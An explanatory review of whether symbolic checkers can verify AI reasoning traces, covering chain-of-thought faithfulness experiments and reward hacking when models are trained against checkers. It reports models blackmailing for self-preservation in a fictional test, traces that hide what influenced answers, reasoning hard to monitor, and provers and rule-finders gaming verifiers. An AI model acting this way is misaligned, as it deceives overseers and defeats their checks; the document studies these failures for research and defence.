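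### A correct theorem about the wrong particle

A formal statement can translate a step perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Lean does only what Krippendorf and colleagues call *verification*, which tests whether the conclusion follows from the formal definitions and assumptions. They use *validation* for checking whether those definitions express the intended physics and whether the model fits the actual system.

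In their example, a particle is represented by a positive mass and a velocity, and its kinetic energy is ½mv². Lean proves that this energy is never negative. If a trace uses the same formula for an electron at 90% of the speed of light, the translation can match the trace word for word and Lean will accept the calculation, but the formula gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy. A better translation would not catch this error, because the trace itself used the wrong formula.

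### Measuring false passes

*FaithformBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often a pass is false. It starts with reasoning steps that people have marked as valid and alters each one in a way that usually makes it wrong. A model translates both versions into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove or refute each statement. If the prover proves an altered step or refutes an original one, the translation probably didn't match the step. A weaker prover leaves more cases undecided and so misses more mistranslations, which means the method gives a minimum rate of mistranslation.

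To settle the question, researchers would need errors that models make on their own. Experts would first label steps from ordinary traces as right or wrong, without seeing any formal version. The complete system would then translate each step into a formal statement and check it. Without knowing the verdicts, a second group of experts would compare each formal statement with the original sentence and record the type of any mismatch.

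The results should include both the share of passes that are false and the share of wrong steps that pass, which can differ widely. Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and the checker passes 20% of the wrong steps and 80% of the correct ones. Then only 6 of the 782 passes are false, or 0.8%, even though one wrong step in five passes. Measuring that one-in-five rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 wrong steps, which would mean labelling more than 8,000 steps to find them. Planting errors would take less work, but planted errors can't replace natural ones, because a translator might repair an obvious planted error and faithfully copy a plausible natural one, or the reverse.

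## Does the checked text show how the model reached its answer?

Even if every formal statement matches its sentence and every sentence passes, the model may not have reached its answer by the steps it wrote. People do this when they recognize the answer to a sum and then write out the working because a teacher wants to see it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, therefore separates the faithfulness of a trace, which is whether it shows how the model reached its answer, from its validity, which is whether the reasoning is correct. A trace can be faithful even if it is full of mistakes. Symbolic checkers test only validity, so a trace that passes them can still have little to do with the answer.

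### Changing a claim to see whether it matters

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the total is 408. A researcher can test whether the total depends on the first line by changing 340 to 350, leaving the second line alone and having the model produce the total again. If the model now gives 418, it was using the first line. If it still gives 408, it may not have been using that line, or it may have detected the error and disregarded the changed line.

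*Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, writes the new answer as

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, …, sₙ*)

where q is the question, s′ₖ is the altered step, and the asterisk on sₙ means that the model writes the later steps again after the change. Other experiments keep the later steps and regenerate only the answer.

Any edit can disturb a model, so these experiments need a control that changes the wording but not the meaning, such as a synonym. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses such a control. In its test, a program changes one intermediate value in a task and calculates what the answer should become, and the model passes only if it reaches that new answer. In the multiplication example, the model would have to answer 418, not 412.

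### Corrupting the traces of chemistry models

Li and colleagues ran such experiments on the chemistry models whose fabricated groups they had counted. These models are open, so the researchers could edit the full reasoning trace.

They first replaced one correct functional group in a trace with a wrong one and measured how much this changed the probability the model assigned to its original, correct answer. For Chem-R, the average log-probability of each token in the answer fell by 0.0007. Making the same change in the molecule's description lowered it by 0.20, which makes each token about 18% less likely on average.

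Li and colleagues then corrupted every functional-group claim in a trace and had the model write its answer again. The table shows how many of Chem-R's correct answers became wrong. The first three rows cover describing molecules, producing them from descriptions, and retrosynthesis. The next two compare the two kinds of corruption on the same responses, and the last two cover only traces that contain a SMILES draft.

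| Change | Correct answers tested | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for the groups in the trace | 4,936 | 2.3% |
| Wrong groups in the trace | 4,950 | 7% |
| Another molecule's whole trace | 4,950 | About 30% |
| Wrong groups in the trace, paired cases | 669 | 5.1% (34) |
| Wrong groups in the input, paired cases | 669 | 41.3% (276) |
| Wrong groups in traces with a draft | Not given | 5.7% |
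| Wrong SMILES draft in the same traces | Not given | 11.4% |

Across three models and two groups of tasks, corrupting the trace spoiled 1–11% of correct answers, and corrupting the input spoiled 16–78%.

The high figures for the input partly reflect correct behavior. If the description now asks for an amine instead of an acid, a model that follows it should produce a different molecule, which this test counts as wrong. The comparison still shows that the models respond to a wrong group in the input. The claims in the trace also had some effect, since wrong groups spoiled about three times as many answers as synonyms did.

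The effect on the answer's probability was just as small for groups that the model had worked out itself, so it probably isn't explained by the trace repeating the description and the model recovering the correct group from the description. About 70% of the correct answers stayed correct even with a trace about a different molecule, so Chem-R can often get from the input to the answer without a relevant trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a prompt-to-answer shortcut.

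Chem-R often drafts fragments of a structure in SMILES before giving its answer. Replacing these drafts with a valid but wrong structure spoiled twice as many answers as replacing the group names. It spoiled 11.5% of answers even in traces with only partial structures, so the effect did not depend on the draft already containing the finished answer. In a version of Chem-R trained further to avoid fabrications, wrong drafts spoiled 31.9% of answers and wrong group names only 1.8%. ChemDFM-R rarely writes such drafts and may rely more on names and positions.

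The claims RDKit can check most easily were therefore not the ones the answer mainly depended on. Confirming every functional group in a Chem-R trace would verify the explanation but reveal little about how the model found the molecule. RDKit can also read the drafts, but a SMILES fragment is not true or false. A program could test whether the fragment appears in the final answer, but a missing fragment is not necessarily a mistake, because a model can reasonably try one and then discard it.

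MolLean avoids part of this problem because Li and Bian take the answer from the molecule built in the trace, so changing an edit changes the answer. But when the model proposes the whole molecule in one step, as it did with the 25-carbon molecule, the trace still doesn't show why the model chose it.

### Why artificial edits can mislead

A model may ignore an edited sentence because the sentence looks out of place. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with open reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to preserve itself. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning traces. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail.

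The researchers then had the model generate many sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The models were more likely to ignore or overwrite the artificial sentences.

Li and colleagues' wrong groups were artificial too, so the 1–11% may understate how much the models use such claims. The wrong SMILES drafts were equally artificial but had twice the effect in Chem-R. The finding that drafts matter more than group names is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

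Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the trace. Even then, removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the models' decision to blackmail, so this stated motive did little to produce the action. Removing plans had more effect.

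Another of their experiments shows how a trace can affect the answer yet leave out the reason for it. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose traces that never mentioned the hint, removed the hint from the questions, and gave the model increasingly long portions of each trace. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, a sign that it reconsidered less. A checker could pass every sentence in such a trace, because the bias can lie in which facts the model mentions and which it never rechecks.

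Li and colleagues tested only correct answers, which introduces another bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* treats this bias as a selection effect. Correct answers may come mostly from problems that a model can solve without its trace, which would make the trace look less important than it is on harder problems.

### Faithfulness in frontier models

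Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without editing any traces. They gave 15 frontier models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions and collected ten responses to each question. The questions in a pair differed only in the order of the things compared, so if the answer to one is yes, the answer to the other must be no.

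Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, the stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates cover only one kind of unfaithfulness.

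A checker could easily catch some of these cases by looking up facts in a database. For the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only altered facts, such as a different release date for the same film. In another 18%, the model used the same facts both times but switched its argument, so looking up the facts would find no error.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 newer and older models by removing one reasoning step at a time and checking whether the answer changed. They also checked whether the model could recover the answer from each step alone. The table shows both results for labelling film reviews as positive or negative and for solving GSM8K maths problems.

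| Model | Reviews: removing a step changes the answer | Reviews: one step is enough | Maths: removing a step changes the answer | Maths: one step is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

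In one medical question, a patient with bladder cancer developed ringing in the ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus identified the drug as cisplatin in its first step and described how cisplatin damages DNA in its second. An expert would approve both steps, but removing either one did not change the model's correct answer.

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this decorative, but their test can't establish that, because a strong model can solve an easy problem again from the question or reconstruct a missing step from the others. They reply that for this to explain a figure of 0.1%, GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. Two would be enough, since removing a step from one would leave the other intact.

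The results for o4-mini are also hard to accept. A single step recovered its answer on the reviews only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between positive and negative should match about half the time. The researchers credit the model's training with making every step matter, but most likely the model often gave no readable answer when its steps were incomplete, and the test counted this as a change.

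Task difficulty seems to matter too. Removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when the researchers wrote reviews with a single clear cue, and 35% of the time when they wrote reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story.

Other studies look at when the answer becomes fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the trace off at successive points and measures the model's confidence in its answers, without inserting any strange text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and removes everything after it. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary of that work, steps stop influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through. A checker gives steps after that point the same weight as earlier ones.

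There is also good evidence that models use their reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the reasoning of open models. This reduced how often DeepSeek-R1 gave the targeted answer from 99.7% to 26.4% when the inserted reason was extreme, and to 43.6% when it was plausible. But in its own account of the answer, the model disclosed this influence in only 5.1% of the extreme cases and 35.3% of the plausible ones.

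How often a model discloses what influenced its answer varies greatly with the test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that had influenced it, compared with 39% in an earlier study. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may also have changed.

### Full reasoning, summaries and visible answers

All these results depend on which text the researchers could see. Li and colleagues and Macar and colleagues had the full traces of open models. Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not publish their traces. Basu and Chakraborty used ordinary API access, so for o4-mini they could remove steps from the displayed text but not from the hidden reasoning before it.

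Users of closed models usually see the answer and only a summary of the reasoning. For Claude models, the summary is about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), and OpenAI also returns only a summary. Even if a symbolic checker passes every line of a summary, the full reasoning might contain a false step that the summary leaves out. If the checker does find an error, the summary might have introduced it.

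Even full traces may contain less of the reasoning than they used to. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra writes out only the crucial steps and does the elementary ones internally. This is a problem for symbolic checking, because elementary steps, such as short calculations, are the easiest for a program to check.

A standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. A calculation that needs a longer chain of dependent steps has to go through the written text, so we might expect reasoning traces to matter more on hard problems. Astra runs part of its network repeatedly (Fortune, 2026), so it can do more of these steps without writing them down. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as replying that the hidden depth is not substantially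 greater than GPT-4's.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a way to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and wants developers to disclose such information. A low estimate would mean that a trace could leave out little of this reasoning, but it would not show that what the model did write was faithful.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that auditors need methods beyond reading it. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model's reasoning about being graded was "not always verbalized", and describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

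### When a verified argument is enough

Some people think faithfulness matters little if the argument is sound. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be just as good if the agents had found it by luck. On this view, the main attraction of symbolic checking is that people can check an argument without trusting its source, and requiring faithfulness gives up that advantage.

Others reply that an audit of a model has to provide evidence about the model itself. A company deciding whether to deploy a chemistry model needs to know how well it will do on the next molecule, and a supervisor may need to know whether it is pursuing an undisclosed goal. If the model's answers don't depend on the checked claims, a hundred verified traces show mainly that it can write correct explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than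 for certifying correct ones.

If the verified steps are enough to establish the conclusion from premises the reader accepts, it doesn't matter how the model reached it. Most traces outside formal mathematics don't meet this condition. In the ethanol problem, the checkers passed seven lines but did not settle the claim that all the heat enters the water. A reader who accepts that claim because the other seven lines passed is relying on the model's general reliability, so how the model reached its answer still matters when some steps are unchecked.

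To use a passed check as evidence of how a model reached its answer, an auditor would have to show that the model's answers depend on the kinds of claim the checker can decide. The auditor would replace those claims with others the model might plausibly have written, include traces with wrong answers in the test, and compare the results with a control in which the edits preserve the meaning. If the answers change to what the altered claims imply, the check covers claims the model used.

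A more direct test would check whether a passing trace predicts how well the model does on altered versions of the same problem. An auditor could take problems the model answered correctly, separate the traces that passed from those that failed, and give the model reversed or slightly changed versions of each problem. If the model did better on versions of the problems whose traces had passed, and not just because those problems were easier, the verdicts would help in judging the model even without a full account of how it reasons. None of the studies above ran this test with a symbolic checker. For closed models, only the developer, or an auditor with access to the raw reasoning, could run it on the full trace.

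## What happens when models are trained to pass the checks?

FoVer uses the verdicts of symbolic checkers to train a judge. Developers can also use those verdicts to train the model that writes the trace, through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each problem several times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like those with the highest rewards more likely. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), for example, describes rewarding both complete proofs and the individual tactics that Lean accepts. The model may learn from such rewards to reason better, or only to write more text that passes the checks.

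### Different ways to earn the same reward

Suppose a chemistry trace makes eight claims that a toolkit can check, and two are false. If the model learns more chemistry and gets all eight right, its error rate falls from 25% to zero. The rate also falls to zero if the model leaves out the two false claims, or if its only checkable claim is that the molecule contains carbon. A reward based on the error rate alone would be the same in all three cases.

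| Response to the reward | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Real correction | The model names the right group instead of a wrong one | A different checker or an expert finds fewer errors among as many claims |
| Fewer checkable claims | The model stops naming groups | Count the checkable claims per trace |
| Vaguer claims | "A pyridine ring" becomes "a ring" | Test each claim on other molecules and see how many it fits |
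| Trivial claims | "It contains carbon" | Count the claims that pass whatever the problem is |
| Errors in unchecked lines | A true group comes with a false reason for choosing it | Experts label the unchecked sentences before and after training |

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate mathematics into Lean. They rewarded a translation only if it compiled and a language model judged that it matched the original. When they removed the matching check, the model quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. When they removed the compilation check, it copied English sentences from the problem, which matched the original but were not Lean. With both checks, a seven-billion-parameter model improved from 4% to 26% on a set of undergraduate problems.

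In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct wrote shorter, less detailed answers. The checker uses language models and web searches, so it is not symbolic, but the incentive is the same. In early experiments, a model also changed the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues added rewards for the number of correct claims and for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's. Hallucination rates then fell by 23 percentage points on average, and answers contained 23% more correct facts.

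### Retraining a chemistry model

The most direct test on reasoning traces is a July 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, who continued training Chem-R with their check for fabricated groups as part of the reward. At four stages of the model's development, they measured the share of claimed groups that were fabricated.

| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original general model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 34.7% |
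| After training on example chemistry solutions | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers only (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the trace | 4.3% |

Rewarding only the answers did not reduce fabrication, which makes sense because two traces with the same answer get the same reward, even if their descriptions of the molecule differ. Adding the check reduced fabrication by about four fifths. The model's task scores did not fall, and its traces stayed about the same length.

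The new reward was

reward = 0.1 · format + 0.4 · answer · clean + 0.4 · (1 − h/100) + 0.2 · g

Here "clean" is 1 if the check finds no fabricated claim and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer earns its 0.4 only with a clean trace. The score h, from 0 to 100, combines several kinds of error in the trace and the answer. The last term rewards the model for naming groups that are really there:

g = 2 · min(v, 5)/5 · v/(v + f)

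where v is the number of different groups the check verified and f the number it found to be fabricated. A trace with five verified groups and no fabrications has g = 2, which adds 0.4 to the reward. With only one verified group, g is 0.4 and adds 0.08. Leaving out four true claims therefore costs 0.32, almost as much as getting the answer wrong. Repeating a group earns nothing, and neither does a generic claim such as "it has a ring".

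These rules should discourage the model from making fewer or vaguer claims, but Li and colleagues do not compare the number of claims per trace before and after training. Traces of the same length can still contain fewer checkable claims. The researchers published their records for every response, so others could make the comparison.

The same program supplied the reward and measured the result. It recognizes only a fixed list of chemical terms, so the result could still be 4.3% if the model had started to express false claims in words that are not on the list. The program also doesn't test explanations of how a reaction works, and nobody has measured whether those became more or less accurate.

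The share of traces that contain the complete final answer rose from 14% to 22%, which suggests that the model may have found a shortcut. The check accepts a group if it appears in the model's own answer, so a model can choose a molecule early and then describe it correctly. Li and colleagues raise this possibility, and their tests with altered traces are consistent with it. In traces with a SMILES draft, wrong group names spoiled fewer correct answers after the retraining than before, so the answers depended even less on the claims, although the claims had become more accurate.

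The retrained model is therefore more useful to a chemist who reads its descriptions of molecules, but it has not been shown to reason better. The result comes from one training run on one model.

### What the reward in Physics-R1 tests

A reward can also check less than its name suggests. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on physics problems with two rewards. One gave credit only for a correct final answer. The other added four terms for the working and limited the total to between −1 and 1.

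| Term | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The final answer is correct, within 1% for numbers |
| Format | +0.1 | There is something in the answer box |
| Dimensional consistency | +0.15 | The trace contains units, and SymPy recognizes all of them |
| Symbolic form | +0.2 | SymPy can read the top and bottom of at least one fraction |
| Conservation | −0.25 | Energy or momentum is off by more than 5%, on problems with the necessary data |

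Suppose a trace contains the line "2 kg × 3 m = 6 N". The line earns the 0.15 for dimensional consistency because SymPy recognizes all three units, even though a kilogram times a metre is not a newton. The vector calculation described earlier would catch the mismatch. The term for symbolic form has the same weakness, because any readable fraction earns it, whether or not it belongs in the solution.

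Yang illustrates the effect with eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 19.6 N. The four correct attempts all earn 1, because the limit removes any extra credit. The four wrong ones earn different amounts:

| Final answer | Units | Fraction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0 | Yes | Yes | 0.45 |
| 42.0 | No | Yes | 0.30 |
| 19.8 | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| None | No | No | 0 |

Training compares each attempt's score with the group average, here 0.625. The first wrong answer scores 0.175 below the average and the near miss of 19.8 scores 0.375 below, so training discourages the near miss more than twice as strongly. In Yang's training data, the extra terms changed the order of 14.3% of pairs of attempts at the same problem, and 87% of those changes were among wrong answers.

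The next table compares the percentage of correct answers under the two rewards after 60 training steps. The first benchmark is multiple choice, and the others require a written answer.

| Benchmark | Before training | Answer only | All five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX | 73.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
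| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 |

The answer-only reward did clearly better on three of the four benchmarks with written answers, but Yang trained with all five terms only once. On PhysReason, two more answer-only runs scored about 43%, 11 points above the first, so runs with the same reward can differ by more than the 8.9-point gap between the two rewards. The gap on PhysOlym-A, a set of olympiad problems, is more convincing because all three answer-only runs scored between 25.0% and 28.2%.

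Yang has not yet run versions that add or remove one term at a time, so nobody knows whether the unit term did any harm. The experiment is evidence against rewarding the appearance of physics, but it provides little evidence about rewarding steps that pass a real check. In *Axiomatic World Modeling*, where the tests covered actual physical laws, accuracy on PhysReason rose.

### Models that exploit their checkers

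Even a checker that tests a real property of an answer can accept one that doesn't do what the task asked. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. The checker tested only whether the answer put each train in the right group, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed.

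To find such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and rechecked the same answers. A rule about red cars still passes after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The table shows how many of 1,000 answers passed the first check and failed the second.

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning effort | 32 |
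| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 |

With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more than 80 shortcuts. Most shortcuts were on the harder problems, where finding a real rule takes more work. Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. As far as is known, none of the models in the last row were trained this way. Olmo 3 32B was, but it took no shortcuts, so this training doesn't always lead to them.

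A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming check. After about 250 steps, the first copy began to score higher on the original checker than on the renaming check. By step 500 the difference was about 3.5 points out of 10, while for the second copy it stayed close to zero.

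Formal proof has this problem too, because the software around a proof assistant can have flaws that its kernel does not. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) listed the axioms behind every proof by three AI provers that compiled in Lean. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B depended on the axiom behind `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, although a text search for the word found nothing. The table shows the effect on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. In the guided search, attempts that compiled earned a reward, which steered later attempts.

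| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, more than 40% of the apparent successes from each method were invalid. The guided search found more valid proofs than the other method and more invalid ones, in about the same proportion.

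*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Lean's developers have since fixed the flaw, and warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The audit doesn't support such a broad claim, because the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, were also trained on feedback from Lean, and none of their successful proofs depended on the placeholder.

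Researchers disagree about how far training makes such problems worse. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training still works when the checker is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any exploitation comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies exploitation. The kind of error probably matters more than the rate. A model can learn to produce a particular kind of wrong answer if the checker always passes it, but there is no pattern to learn if the checker passes wrong answers at random.

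### Why the training record cannot reveal false passes

A developer who sees the reward rise can't tell from the reward alone whether the model is improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for a checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If p is the share of responses the checker accepts, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then

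correct responses = p(1 − q)

Suppose training raises the share of responses that pass the check from 60% to 90%, while the share of passing responses that are wrong rises from 30% to 60%. If every pass earns the same reward and failures earn none, the average reward rises by half, but the share of all responses that pass and are correct falls from 42% to 36%.

In the simulations, the outcome depended on how many accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved throughout. When 30% were wrong, correctness improved and then declined, and when 50% were wrong, it fell from the beginning. A checker's false passes are therefore worth measuring before training starts.

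Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the training record can detect the wrong responses. The record contains the problems, the responses and the checker's verdicts. These would be the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong, because correctness affects training only through the verdicts. Reading the responses can help only if the reader knows something about the subject that the checker doesn't test.

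In one experiment, a small language model was trained to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each problem came with a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, which made the shortcut easy to find. After training, 99.4% of the model's responses passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct.

### Defenses and their costs

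One defense is to look for the checker's flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by *fuzzing*, which means feeding the checker many unusual or faulty outputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. Fuzzing takes far fewer resources than a failed training run, but it finds only the kinds of flaw that the test outputs cover. For Lean, the main remedy is to list the axioms behind each proof, which takes one extra command, and give no reward if any are forbidden. Helff and colleagues' renaming check is also easy to run, but it needs problems in which the names are arbitrary, such as a puzzle where "train 3" can become "train 8". It can't swap "benzene" for "toluene" in a chemistry problem, because those names refer to different molecules.

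Developers can also withhold reward from trivial output. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications, which state what a program must do. A specification that is always true passes verification, so it could receive more reward than a meaningful one that fails. The method gives such specifications no reward. However, it is difficult to list every form of triviality in advance.

A stricter rule is to reward the model only when every check passes. If all its attempts at a hard problem earn zero, the model has nothing to learn from. *AuXSpec* (2026), which also covers program specifications, avoids this by rewarding each stage the model completes. Each stage can create a new shortcut, which the developers then have to block with another rule. Yang's answer-only reward has the opposite drawback, since the model learns nothing from problems it never solves, and Yang removes those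 from training.

A learned judge can catch responses that satisfy the rules but not the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that the judge needs extra memory and computation throughout training. A judge also makes mistakes, and repeated attempts make it more likely to accept a wrong response. In tests by Huang and colleagues, one judge rejected 79.7% of deliberately wrong translations of undergraduate problems. If its mistakes are independent, it would reject eight wrong translations in a row only 16% of the time (0.797⁸).

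Penalizing unchecked claims would stop a model from moving its errors to lines the checker can't read. The closest existing example is PRoSFI, which gives a lower reward to answers with unverified steps. In ordinary prose, such a penalty would also discourage true and useful sentences that no tool can check. Even without training, VeriCoT's feedback led a model to delete its doubt about jurisdiction from a legal answer.

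None of these measures shows whether the model has improved, so a developer also needs a *held-out checker*, which isn't used to compute the reward. Huang and colleagues used one language model as the judge during training and another for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of their checker and evaluated with the original. The two versions work in the same way, so they probably miss many of the same errors. Chen and colleagues present the result as only partial evidence that the model had not adapted to one checker.

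Correctness labels from outside the checker give better evidence and can also improve the training. Moya and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with true labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses, and used the labels to steer the model away from false passes. The share of correct responses was 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response. A program can easily label digit sequences, but for chemistry explanations or research proofs, experts would have to read the traces, and their labels would contain mistakes.

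A developer could combine these ideas to find out what Chem-R learned from its retraining. The reward would still cover functional groups. RDKit would also check molecular formulas and ring counts, but those results would never affect the reward. Chemists would label a sample of the sentences that RDKit can't check. If errors fell in all three kinds of claims while the number of claims stayed the same, the model would probably be describing molecules more accurately in general. The developer would lose some useful training signal by keeping the formula and ring checks out of the reward. They would also have to avoid using those checks or the chemists' labels to choose among training runs, because they would then be selecting models for doing well on them.
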